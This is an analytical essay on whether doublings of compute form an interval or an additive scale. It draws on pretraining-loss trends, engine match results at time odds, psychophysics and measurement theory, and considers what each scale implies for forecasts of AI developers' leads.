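In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that make the yearly sums look less regular. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed tracking AI progress by pretraining loss, a model's loss after the first stage of its training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

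Under a fixed scaling law, each equal drop in loss takes more doublings of compute than the last. If all the models lay on one such curve, effective compute must have started doubling more than seven times as often. A forecast that adds the same number of doublings every year would have missed this. The loss figures alone can't show how much of the change came from larger training runs, how much from better algorithms, and how much from algorithms that help only in larger runs.

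The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a less dramatic explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so two years of research and a large amount of unused computing power could have taken effect at nearly the same time. The doublings would then have accumulated throughout those years, and the company would have used them only later.

The measurements may also be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had acknowledged using little test data.

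Even accurate loss figures omit some of developers' work, because pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and attributed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to later training and reasoning. Measured by loss, the move to reasoning models added almost no effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate, apparently based on task performance, that the same move was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or 3.3 doublings. Loss and task performance can rank the same models differently, so one is not a monotone rescaling of the other, and each needs its own exchange rates.

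## Whether equal gains per doubling are a finding or a choice of scale

Liedes objected to Felten in the dispute over chess ratings that only the order of players is real. A sceptic about constant gains can extend this objection to compute. Capability rises with compute, and any rising curve becomes a straight line if we stretch some parts of the vertical axis and squeeze others. So we can always find a score that gains a constant amount per doubling, and finding one shows nothing about the system.

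### One curve, several scales

Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of questions correctly, then 40%, 60% and 80% as its compute doubles three times. The table gives its gains on three scales. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the last column counts how many times the error rate halves.

| Compute | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Gain in log-odds | Halvings of the error rate |
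|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 40% | 20 points | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 60% | 20 points | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 80% | 20 points | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For one system on one test, the sceptic is right that equal gains per doubling are a choice of scale. The model's answers are the same in every column, but the gains are equal in accuracy, nearly equal in log-odds and growing in halvings of the error rate. We could straighten even a very irregular curve by changing the scale. If the accuracies after successive doublings were 20%, 21%, 22% and 80%, we could score the model by the number of doublings it needed to reach each accuracy, and it would gain one point per doubling.

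The argument that equal gains are a choice of scale weakens when one scale has to fit several sets of results. Suppose one model scores 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% over three successive doublings of compute, and a second scores 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% at the same levels of compute. For both models to have constant gains per doubling on a shared scale, 30% and 40% would both have to be halfway between 20% and 60%. No rescaling can do that and keep 40% above 30%.

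Chess ratings provide a real example. Regan's notes for the University at Buffalo compare players' ratings with how often they chose a chess engine's top move and with their average loss, meaning how much worse their moves were on average than the engine's. In games from 2010 to 2019, average loss followed a straight line against rating, while the share of matching moves followed a curve. In March 2024 the World Chess Federation compressed ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range 1400 to 2000. In games from later that year, the share of matching moves followed a straight line, but average loss curved below 1800. The new ratings did not make both measures linear, though Regan suspects that his formula for average loss may be responsible, and the players had also changed.

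The federation changed ratings below 2000 because they had been predicting results poorly. A 400-point gap in that range became 240 points, which lowered the stronger player's expected score from 91% to 80%. Most relabellings of Elo would make its predictions worse, so a rating scale is much less arbitrary than Liedes suggested.

### Match scores that depend only on a ratio

For games, a constant gain per doubling means that a program playing a copy of itself with half the compute wins the same share of the points at every level of compute. It should do as well with 4,000 positions per move against 2,000 as with 4 million against 2 million. This claim doesn't depend on ratings, because changing the scale for playing strength doesn't change how many games each side won.

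A stronger claim covers every ratio. Under ratio dependence, the expected score of a copy with compute x against a copy with compute y is

score = F(x / y)

where F is some increasing function. The logarithm of x/y is log x − log y, so differences in log compute are enough to predict every score.

No other kind of scale can do this. Suppose s is another increasing scale of compute whose differences predict every score. Then s(x) − s(y) must also depend only on x/y, so we can write it as K(x/y). The step from z to x equals the step from z to y plus the step from y to x, which gives

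K(x/z) = K(y/z) + K(x/y)

K therefore turns multiplication into addition, and the only increasing functions that do so are multiples of the logarithm. So s(x) = a × log(x) + b, where a > 0. We can choose only the unit, a, and the zero, b, so log compute is an interval scale.

If Elo ratings also predict every score exactly, then Elo is one of these scales and must rise in a straight line with log compute, so the straight line follows from the match results. But scores can depend only on the compute ratio even where the Elo formula fails. For example, a player with twice its opponent's compute might always score 64%, which is a lead of 100 Elo points, while a player with four times the compute always scores 80%. That is a lead of 241 points, although two doublings worth 100 points each should add up to 200.

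Ratios on this scale are meaningless, as they are in degrees Celsius. A program that has had 20 doublings is not twice as strong as one that has had 10, because if we had started counting five doublings later, the figures would be 15 and 5.

### Why 2:1 matches are not enough

Suppose a chess program always plays the move from its last completed search, and each extra ply doubles the time needed. It finishes 10 plies in one second, 11 in two seconds and 12 in four, so doubling the time always adds exactly one ply. If each ply adds 100 Elo points, then in a match between two copies of the program, the copy with twice as much time is always 100 points stronger, however much time the other has.

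The gain from tripling the time, unlike the gain from doubling it, depends on the starting time. Going from 1 second to 3 takes the program from 10 plies to 11, a gain of 100 points. Going from 1.5 seconds to 4.5 takes it from 10 plies to 12, a gain of 200. The 2:1 matches can't show this because they never compare times less than a factor of two apart. Adam Hair's data in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* cover 25 different node counts, but they can't show it either because every match had 2:1 odds.

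If differences on some scale predict the scores, then constant results at compute ratios of 2:1 and 3:1 are enough to show that the scores depend only on the ratio of compute. This is because combinations of doublings, triplings and their inverses can come as close as we like to any other ratio. For example, tripling compute twice and then halving it three times multiplies it by 9/8.

Matches at 4:1 compute help test whether there is a scale whose differences predict scores. Suppose the side with more compute scores 64% in every 2:1 match, but in 4:1 matches it scores 76% between slow copies and 85% between fast ones. On such a scale, the equal 2:1 scores would make every doubling the same step, so every 4:1 match would have to give the same score. The differing 4:1 scores would therefore rule out any such scale.

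### Fechner's logarithmic law

In 1860 the German scientist Gustav Fechner used the same mathematics to measure sensation. The physiologist Ernst Weber had found that the smallest increase in a weight that people can notice is a roughly constant fraction of the weight. If the fraction is 5%, it takes about 14 just-noticeable steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 14 to get from 200 to 400. If each step also adds the same amount of sensation, sensation rises with the logarithm of weight.

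Psychologists can define a just-noticeable difference as the increase that people judge correctly in, for example, 75% of trials. A close equivalent in engine matches is the compute ratio at which the faster copy scores 75%.

Constant just-noticeable steps leave the same gap as 2:1 matches. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) point out in *The Fechnerian Idea* that these steps give equal sensation differences for equal ratios only when the stimuli are a whole number of steps apart. They also recovered a largely forgotten derivation by Fechner that does not use just-noticeable steps. Fechner assumed that the dissimilarity of two stimuli depends only on their ratio and that dissimilarities add, which gives the same equation as for K above.

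Algom, in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, treats the ratio assumption and Weber's finding as separate principles, either of which can hold without the other. For compute, a constant 2:1 score resembles Weber's finding, but the uniqueness of log compute depends on the ratio assumption.

### Luce and Edwards, and Stevens

In 1958 Luce and the psychologist Ward Edwards objected to the better-known version of Fechner's argument, which treats just-noticeable steps as infinitely small and adds them up by integration. Algom explains that integrating in this way generally contradicts the assumption that the steps are equal. Suppose the just-noticeable increase is the square root of the stimulus intensity, so it is 1 at an intensity of 1 and 10 at an intensity of 100. Integration gives the scale 2√S, on which the step at intensity 1 is 0.83 and the step at intensity 100 is 0.98.

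Luce and Edwards accepted that integration gives the right logarithmic curve if Weber's finding holds. Their objection therefore matters only where ratio dependence fails. It may partly explain why Stockfish's gain from 1% speedups, scaled up to a full doubling, was so much larger than its gain in actual 2:1 matches. Adding up the gains from small speedups assumes that they predict the result of a match with a large speed advantage.

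Luce and others proposed the stricter task of finding a scale whose differences predict how often people judge one stimulus greater than another. Dzhafarov and Colonius call this "Fechner's problem", and it may have no solution. They prefer to add up small sensitivities, which works in more cases. That generality is a drawback for compute, because we can add up small gains along almost any smooth curve, much as the sceptic can straighten any curve, and the resulting scale need not predict the result of any match between distant copies.

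S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected Fechner's assumption that just-noticeable steps are equal in subjective size. Stevens (1957) argued in *On the psychophysical law* that the steps grow as the stimulus gets stronger for sensations of "how much", such as loudness, but are roughly equal for sensations of "what kind" or "where", such as pitch. Stevens (1958) concluded in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* that equal ratios of a stimulus produce equal ratios of sensation, so sensation rises as a power of the stimulus. According to RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, the exponent can be above or below 1, and it equals 1 for the perceived length of lines.

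Weber's finding is consistent with both Fechner's logarithmic law and Stevens's power law. Fechner's law follows if each just-noticeable step adds a fixed amount to sensation, and Stevens's follows if each step multiplies sensation by a fixed factor.

The same choice exists in games. Where the Elo formula and ratio dependence both hold, each doubling adds a constant number of Elo points and multiplies Bradley–Terry strength by a constant factor. Both descriptions predict the same scores. Match results can show which steps are equal, but not whether to describe them as additions or multiplications, so Liedes's objection holds to that extent. Stevens had further evidence because he asked listeners to assign numbers to loudness, though Algom argues that he never justified treating those numbers as the sensation itself.

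Stevens also warned against using the variability of judgements as a unit of distance on scales of quantity. This doubt applies fully to Elo, because Elo points depend on how much players' results vary. A handicap stone in Go is worth more Elo points between strong players than between weak ones, probably because strong players' results vary less. So a constant gain in Elo need not mean a constant improvement in play.

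### Where the test holds and where it fails

Most of the chess and Go experiments used 2:1 time odds. The site rebel13.nl also reports matches between copies of Stockfish 14 and between copies of Komodo Dragon 2.5, at time odds of up to 16:1. The table gives the score of the copy with more time. If the score depended only on the ratio of the two copies' times, the scores in each row would be equal.

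| Engine and time ratio | Slower copy has 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14, 2:1 | 55.4% | 55.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Stockfish 14, 4:1 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 54.6% | – |
| Stockfish 14, 8:1 | 62.5% | 61.4% | – | – |
| Stockfish 14, 16:1 | 66.8% | – | – | – |
| Dragon 2.5, 2:1 | 57.4% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 53.4% |
| Dragon 2.5, 4:1 | 64.1% | 63.3% | 61.8% | – |
| Dragon 2.5, 8:1 | 70.7% | 66.5% | – | – |
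| Dragon 2.5, 16:1 | 74.4% | – | – | – |

Stockfish's score at 4:1 odds falls by more than 5 percentage points. Dragon's score changes little at 4:1 but falls by 4 points at 2:1. Both drops are larger than chance would usually produce, so neither engine's score depends only on the ratio.

Log compute doesn't solve Fechner's problem for Dragon, but another scale might. If we count Dragon's four successive doublings as steps of 10, 9, 8 and 7, differences on the resulting scale put all ten of its match scores in the right order. This is weak evidence, because many other sets of shrinking steps would do the same.

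In the wider test of eleven engines at 2:1 odds, all eleven also gained fewer Elo points going from 8 to 16 seconds than from 1 to 2. If the true gains were constant, each engine would have an even chance of showing a fall, and all eleven would do so about once in 2,000 trials. With draws left out, the gain still falls for ten of the eleven, which would happen by chance about once in 170 trials. The exception is Dragon 2.5, which lost almost no games in its last match, so its win/loss rating is unreliable.

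The main cases compare as follows.

| System | Gain at successive doublings | Likely cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1, chess | nearly constant | none established |
| Gaviota, chess | falls by a third, but only slightly without draws | mostly draws |
| Komodo 9.3, chess | falls by nearly two thirds, and by over a quarter without draws | mostly draws |
| MoGo, full-board Go | falls steeply | the program |
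| Random-game player, ConHex | rises, then falls | near-random play at first, then the limit of the method |
| Hex players, more training | nearly constant, then vanishes | perfect play |

We can distinguish these causes with further tests. If draws are responsible, the fall should disappear when we exclude them, as it nearly does for Gaviota. If the program is already close to perfect play, a perfect solver should do hardly any better, as Neumann and Gros confirmed in Connect Four. MoGo's gains shrank while it was still far weaker than later Go programs, so its own methods must have been limiting it.

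Ratio dependence must eventually fail in any game with perfect play, because two copies that both play perfectly split the points whatever their budgets. Log compute can therefore be an interval scale for a program only over a limited range. That range covers most of the improvement from random to perfect play for Hex players given more training. The 2:1 results for Fruit and Gaviota are encouraging, but nobody has shown that other ratios give equally good results.

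Language models answering questions have no opponent with a compute budget, so the test can't be run on them directly. METR similarly assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the ratio between the task's length and the model's time horizon. Fogelson and colleagues cite METR's finding that models succeed half the time on tasks about five times as long as those on which they succeed 80% of the time. If that factor is the same for weak and strong models, equal ratios of task length are equal steps in difficulty. This would not show whether each doubling of compute multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor.

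### Gaps that close on one scale and widen on another

The choice of scale can reverse a forecast. Fogelson and colleagues consider two developers who benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. One spends a fixed amount on training each year, while the frontier developer triples its spending every year. By their estimates, effective compute grows about 3.8-fold a year for the first developer and 11.4-fold for the second, or 1.9 and 3.5 doublings. The frontier developer's lead therefore grows by about 1.6 doublings a year.

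They call a metric "meek" if the gap in scores between two such developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it does not. Any rising score with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. For a score P(C) that rises without limit as compute C grows, the gap closes if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0

The proof assumes that the score rises smoothly and that its slope against log log C eventually moves in only one direction. After t years, the developers have gained about 3.5t and 1.9t doublings. The difference between these numbers keeps growing, but their ratio stays near 1.8. Taking another logarithm turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so the gap between their scores closes exactly when the score's slope against log log C approaches zero.

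The frontier developer's lead eventually vanishes if the gain from the nth doubling shrinks faster than 1/n. This happens if each doubling gains 13% less than the last, as in Laskos's fit for Komodo 5. If successive doublings gain 100, 50, 33 and 25 points, following 100/n, the developer keeps a lasting lead of about 60 points. If every doubling gains 100 points, the lead grows by about 160 points a year.

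Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the reversal with time horizons. In their stylised projection, the frontier horizon starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and doubles every seven months. The fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed.

| Years after GPT-4 | Horizon, frontier | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
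|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

Between the fifth year and the tenth, the same progress widens the gap in time horizon from about 35 hours to more than 14,000 and narrows the gap in success on one-hour tasks from 27 percentage points to less than three.

Accuracy results can also be meek or mighty, depending on the scale. If a model must write T tokens correctly to answer a question, and its chance of error on each is a small number L, its chance of failing is about L × T. If L falls as a power of training compute, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the number of times the failure rate has halved. Accuracy is meek because it cannot exceed 100%, while the number of halvings is mighty because it has no limit. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each halving takes about 90 times as much training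 compute, or 6.5 doublings. Their derivation makes the idealised assumption that errors on different tokens are independent.

They conclude that the metric should depend on what people value. One of their examples compares two software engineers. The first checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so once cheap models are nearly always right, a better model adds little. The second wants to give the agent the longest job it can complete with a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting from larger models.

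The same distinction affects policy. If a capability is dangerous mainly once it crosses a fixed threshold, restricting a rival's access to compute only delays the danger, provided the rival's hardware and algorithms keep improving. If greater capability always brings a further advantage, the restriction can preserve a lasting lead. If a contract goes to the best model, only the ranking matters, so even a tiny lead can win it.

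## What adds when computing power is combined

Matches at different time odds show, at best, that equal differences in log compute are equal steps in playing strength. For doublings to add as lengths do, there must also be a way to combine one system with 10 doublings and another with 7 into one with 17. Engineers combine computing power in several ways, and each follows a different rule for how the doublings combine.

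### Rods laid end to end

Measurement theory begins with what people can do to objects before they assign any numbers. For rods, they need only two procedures. Laying rods a and b side by side shows which is longer, and laying them end to end makes a new rod, written a ∘ b. Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory* sets out the conditions that these procedures must meet to support an additive scale.

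| Condition | What it means for rods |
|---|---|
| Order | Of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other. If a is at least as long as b, and b as c, then a is at least as long as c. |
| Associativity | Joining a to b and then adding c gives the same length as joining a to the combination of b and c. |
| Monotonicity | a is at least as long as b exactly when a with c on the end is at least as long as b with c on the end. |
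| Positivity | Two copies of a rod, laid end to end, are longer than one. |
| Archimedean condition | Enough copies of any rod, however short, are at least as long as any other rod. |

Joining two rods in either order must also give the same length. Whenever one rod is longer than another, some third rod must be no longer than the difference between them.

These conditions let us measure by counting. If a board is longer than 480 copies of a one-millimetre rod and shorter than 481, its length is between 480 and 481 millimetres, and a shorter rod gives a more exact answer. The Archimedean condition guarantees the count ends. The other conditions guarantee it has only one answer, since once 481 copies are longer than the board, 482 copies are too.

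In 1901 Hölder proved that conditions of this kind guarantee a scale f that preserves the order of the objects and satisfies

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

Any other scale that does both is f multiplied by a positive number, so we can choose the unit but not the zero. Michell (1997) argues that lengths are measurable because real numbers can express the ratios between them. One board is twice as long as another if two copies of the shorter board, laid end to end, match its length.

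The conditions apply to any objects that can be ordered and combined, not just to lengths. We therefore cannot say whether log compute is extensive until we specify what is being combined and how.

### Two computers on one problem

The closest match to laying rods end to end is putting two computers to work on the same problem. Suppose one can do 1,024 operations in the time available and the other 128. Together they do 1,152. In doublings above a single operation, the two budgets are 10 and 7, and the pooled budget is

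log2(1,024 + 128) ≈ 10.17

If one computer does 1,024 operations and another does 128, their budgets are 10 and 7 doublings, counting from one operation. Together they do 1,152 operations, or about 10.17 doublings. Reaching 17 doublings would take 131,072 operations, which is 1,024 times 128. Two budgets of 10 doublings combine to make 11, and two of 20 make 21. The sum of the logarithms also changes with the unit. If we count operations in batches of 128, the same two computers have 3 doublings and 0, which add up to 3, while the pooled budget is about 3.17.

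Compute itself is the additive scale, both when hardware is pooled and when one computer keeps running for longer.

Counting operations treats them all as equally useful, but a program spread over several machines often wastes some. *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*, by Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues, reports that a program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, won just over 70% of games when it ran on eight computers against the same program on one. That is about 147 Elo points, or 49 per doubling. To tell how much strength was lost by dividing the work, we would also need to know how well one computer plays with eight times the thinking time.

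The MoGo experiments in Go compared adding threads with adding time, and four threads played only about as well as one thread given three times as long. Such a loss can break monotonicity. Suppose four slow threads play exactly as well as one thread that is three times as fast. If pooling were monotone, doubling both sides would keep them equal, so eight slow threads would match two fast ones. MoGo lost almost nothing in going from one thread to two, so two fast threads should play about as well as one slow thread given six times as long. If eight slow threads match only one slow thread given five times as long, no rescaling can make pooled machines add. In Pachi, another Go program, adding threads came much closer to matching a proportional increase in time.

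### One speed-up after another

Logarithms do add when engineers make one improvement after another, because the factors multiply, as they do in calculations of effective compute.

Combining two speed-ups means making both changes to the same system. Speed-ups by factors greater than one meet the conditions in the table as long as each still multiplies speed by the same factor when combined with others. A larger speed-up stays larger when the same change follows it, and applying any speed-up twice gives a larger gain than applying it once. Enough small speed-ups together exceed any large one. For example, 695 successive gains of 1% multiply speed by more than 1,000.

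Hölder's theorem then provides an additive scale, the logarithm of the factor. We can choose any unit, such as doublings or tenfold steps, but zero must correspond to a factor of one, meaning no change. A 16-fold speed-up is therefore twice as large as a fourfold one, in the sense that two successive fourfold speed-ups produce it.

Sound engineers add decibels when they combine the gains of amplifiers, but not when they combine the loudness of separate sources. Each tenfold increase in power adds 10 decibels, so a signal that passes through an amplifier with a gain of 20 decibels and then one with a gain of 10 gains 30 in total. But two unrelated noises of 60 decibels each make a noise of about 63, not 120. Eddon's *Intrinsic Explanations and Numerical Representations* gives decibels as an example of a perfectly good scale that is not additive. That is right for the loudness of sources but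 not for the gains of amplifiers. A doubling is about 3 decibels, so compute budgets of 10 and 7 doublings correspond to 30 and 21 decibels, and pooling them gives 30.6.

Doublings from separate speed-ups add only if each speed-up keeps its factor when combined with the others, and some do not. Suppose a chess program spends half its time generating moves and half evaluating positions. Making either part twice as fast cuts the total time to three quarters, a speed-up of 1.33, or 0.42 doublings. Making both parts twice as fast halves the total time, which is one doubling, although the two separate figures add up to only 0.83.

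The gains add up correctly if we measure the second change after making the first. The second change then cuts the running time from three quarters of the original to a half, which is a speed-up of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. Added to the 0.42 doublings from the first change, this gives 1. Gains measured in sequence always add up because they are logarithms of the ratios between successive running times. The claim that an improvement has a fixed size, which an engineer can measure on one system and apply to another, is much stronger.

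Faster chips and longer time limits come close to meeting that standard. Software improvements often do not, because some of the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured overlapped or changed with scale.

### Pooled strength and teams of players

Players have strengths as well as budgets, so we can also ask how strength combines. Suppose a program's Bradley–Terry strength γ grows as its compute to the power b, so that γ = kC^b for some constant k. A copy with strength γ then uses compute (γ/k)^(1/b). If two copies pool their hardware without loss and run as one program, the compute adds, and k cancels from the result:

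γ(pooled) = (γ1^(1/b) + γ2^(1/b))^b

If strength is proportional to compute raised to the power b, pooling the compute of two equal players gives 2^b times the strength of either one. Strengths therefore add only when b is 1, as in the random-number model. For example, players with strengths 3 and 4 have a pooled strength of 5 if b is 0.5, 7 if b is 1, and about 8.3 if b is 1.25, as in Hex.

Whatever b is, the quantity that adds is γ^(1/b), which is compute in another unit. Luce and Narens (1983) describe a general pattern of this kind. Mass adds when we put objects together, which gives one way to build a scale for it. Mass also depends on two factors, substance and volume, which gives a second way. When an attribute has both kinds of scale, one is a power of the other. For a chess program, the two factors could be speed and thinking time. Their product ranks programs correctly, and so does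 its square root. Successive speed-ups multiply on both scales, but only the product adds when we pool machines.

When hardware is pooled, a single program still chooses the moves. Programmers have also built teams in which each program searches separately and the team plays one of the moves they propose. Hoki and colleagues designed one such team, Akara 2010, which took a majority vote among four different shogi programs. In October 2010 it became the first machine to beat a professional shogi player in a public game. In tests, Hoki and colleagues had the team and each program play 1,000 games against Gekisashi, one of the four, at four seconds per move.

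Each program's odds of winning against Gekisashi give its strength as a multiple of Gekisashi's. The strengths are 0.56 for GPS Shogi, 0.59 for YSS, 1 for Gekisashi and 1.63 for Bonanza, for a total of 3.78. If strengths added, the team would have won 79% of its games. It won 73%, which corresponds to a strength of 2.70. The team was much stronger than any of its members, but the shortfall from the sum is too large to be due to chance.

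The table compares this team with two others, from experiments in chess and shogi described below.

| Team | Members' scores alone | Score if strengths added | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shogi programs, majority vote | 36%, 37%, 50%, 62% | 79% | 73% |
| Maia and Leela, manager with one-ply search | 40%, 35% | 54.7% | 47.8% |
| Maia and Leela, trained manager | 40%, 35% | 54.7% | 54.4% |
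| 4 random-evaluation players | 50% each | 80% | 56.5% |
| 8 random-evaluation players | 50% each | 89% | 67.9% |
| 16 random-evaluation players | 50% each | 94% | 71.2% |

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested a chess team of two neural networks, Leela and Maia, against Stockfish. A separate manager program decided whose move to play. When the manager scored the two suggested moves with a one-ply search, the team scored 47.8%, and stronger versions of that manager reached at most 50.1%. Another manager, trained by reinforcement learning, chose between the players without seeing their moves. With it the team scored 54.4%, almost exactly what adding the two players' strengths predicts. But the players were the same in both cases, so the agreement depended on the manager and is weak evidence for a general rule for combining strengths.

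Obata, Hoki and Ito (2010), in *A discussion on efficiency of consultation method with pseudo-random number*, built teams from a single shogi program. They removed all its knowledge of positions, so that it scored every position it reached with a random number, and gave each team member different random numbers. Each player still tended to choose moves that kept its own options open and restricted its opponent's, because the best of many random scores tends to be higher when there are more moves to choose from. Voting strengthened this shared preference. One player chose the most popular opening move 12.6% of the time, while simulated votes among 16 and 256 players chose it 30% and 88% of the time.

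Combining players by voting raised the team's rating far less than it would have if their strengths simply added, and the gains were uneven. Going from 4 players to 8 raised the rating by about 85 points, and going from 8 to 16 raised it by about 27. In earlier tests, where random numbers were added to the program's normal evaluation, the team won fewer than 60% of its games. Obata and colleagues concluded that voting helps less when the evaluation is more accurate.

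Voting doesn't meet the conditions for an additive scale. Two copies of a program with no randomness always agree, so as a team they play no better than one copy, which violates positivity. A team can also play worse than its strongest member if several weaker players outvote it.

Associativity fails too, because the result can depend on how the players are grouped. Suppose five of nine players want move X and four want move Y. A single vote chooses X. But if they vote in groups of three, one group might favour X 3–0 while the other two each favour Y 2–1, and a vote among the groups then chooses Y. Narens and Luce (1976) observed that most work on measurement has concerned associative operations.

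### Right angles and relativistic speeds

The philosopher Brian Ellis argued in the 1960s that even lengths could be added differently. Instead of laying two rods end to end, we could place them at right angles and count the distance between their free ends as their combined length. By Pythagoras's theorem, rods of 3 and 4 inches then combine to make 5 inches. This operation meets the same conditions as the usual one, but the quantity that adds is the square of the length, which Ellis measured in "dinches", for diagonal inches. The two rods measure 9 and 16 dinches, and the combination measures 25.

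The pooling rule for players gives exactly this arithmetic when b is 0.5. Strength corresponds to inches and compute to dinches, so strengths of 3 and 4 combine to make 5.

Ellis concluded that only convenience favours the usual way of combining lengths, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky accepted his alternative of placing rods at right angles in their standard 1971 work on measurement. *Alternative combining operations in extensive measurement* (1998) disputes this, arguing that no theory of extensive measurement can let one operation replace another when the only effect is to change the numbers. *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* supports this objection by arguing that the combining operation tells us which quantity we are measuring. On that view, combining rods at right angles measures something other than length.

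Eddon separates the choice of how to combine rods from the choice of scale, which Ellis had treated as linked. We can record rods laid end to end in dinches, or rods at right angles in inches, if we replace ordinary addition with a more complicated rule. Similarly, log compute can record pooled hardware if we use log2(2^x + 2^y) in place of x + y. The record would be accurate, but combining budgets of 10 and 7 would still give 10.17 rather than 17.

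This dispute is easier to resolve for computing than for length, because pooling combines machines, while successive speed-ups combine changes to a machine. If the first measures an amount of computation and the second measures the size of an improvement, there is no need to decide which is the true way to combine computing power.

Relativity provides an example in which the familiar scale turns out not to add. If a spaceship moves at half the speed of light and fires a probe forward at half the speed of light relative to itself, the probe moves at 0.8 of the speed of light, not at the speed of light. Speeds u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, combine as

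(u + v) / (1 + uv)

Physicists can restore addition by using rapidity, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The ship and the probe each have a rapidity of 0.549, and the total, 1.099, corresponds to 0.8 times the speed of light. At everyday speeds, rapidity and speed are almost proportional, so adding speeds works well enough.

Elo ratings follow the same mathematics. Let u be player A's lead over B in points per game, and v be B's lead over C. If the Elo formula holds, A's lead over C is given by the expression above. A player who scores 75% leads by 0.5 points per game. If A leads B by that much and B leads C by the same, A leads C by 0.8, which is a score of 90%. Elo differences add as rapidities do, with 191 points for each lead and 382 for both. But this again combines a chain of differences, not the strength of players working together.

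### A greatest player

Positivity fails at perfect play for every operation that we order by results on the board, because more hardware or faster software cannot improve a perfect player. The Archimedean condition can also fail, if no number of copies of some weak method reaches perfect play.

Suppose a program needs four more doublings of speed to play perfectly. After a first improvement of three doublings, a second improvement of either one or three doublings makes it play perfectly, so we cannot tell from its games alone which it received. The two unequal improvements become equal when combined with the same first improvement, which violates monotonicity.

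In 1969, Luce and the psychologist A. A. J. Marley proved a theorem for collections in which some combinations are unavailable and a greatest element may exist. If the remaining conditions hold, an additive scale still works below the maximum, but we cannot use it to add combinations that would exceed the maximum. For the program in the example, one doubling and two doublings still make three, but three and three make only "perfect" because their sum would exceed the maximum.

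No combination of slower speeds reaches the speed of light, so the speed of light has infinite rapidity. Perfect play in a finite game, however, may take only a finite number of doublings, as it did for the Hex players. In that case, a scale of doublings ordered by results stops at a definite point.

A method's strength can also level off well short of perfect play. If Obata's team of random-evaluation players grew without limit, it would always choose the move most popular among its members, even a bad one, so beyond some size, adding players would barely improve its play.

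These limits come from ordering improvements by their effect on play. If we time the program instead, we can still distinguish an eightfold speed-up from a twofold one after its play has become perfect, and the logarithms of the speed-ups still add. Speed-up measured in doublings can therefore be an extensive quantity at any size, even though play can improve only up to a limit.

### Distances and positions

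The best case for calling log compute extensive is that successive speed-ups add on a log scale. Engineers combine speed-ups in practice, and for hardware and thinking time this closely meets the conditions for extensive measurement. The scale has a natural zero, which is no speed-up, and three doublings from a faster chip plus two from a longer time limit make five. This requires no assumption about Elo ratings or a constant gain per doubling.

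However, differences can be added in this way on every interval scale. Successive rises in temperature add, for example, although temperatures themselves do not. The distances between markers on a road also add. A driver who travels 40 kilometres and then 60 has travelled 100 kilometres, but there is no way to combine the 40-kilometre and 60-kilometre markers to make the 100-kilometre marker.

A program's log compute depends on where we start counting, but the size of an improvement, measured in doublings, does not. So log compute is better described as an interval scale, and the doublings between two points on it as an extensive quantity.

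A forecaster can add doublings when one developer's computing budget grows over time, but not when separate developers combine their budgets. If a budget grows by two doublings one year and three the next, it has grown by five. But suppose two developers, each able to train a model with 10^25 operations, merge and pool their hardware. Each budget was about 83 doublings above a single operation, and the combined budget is about 84, because pooling two equal budgets adds one doubling.
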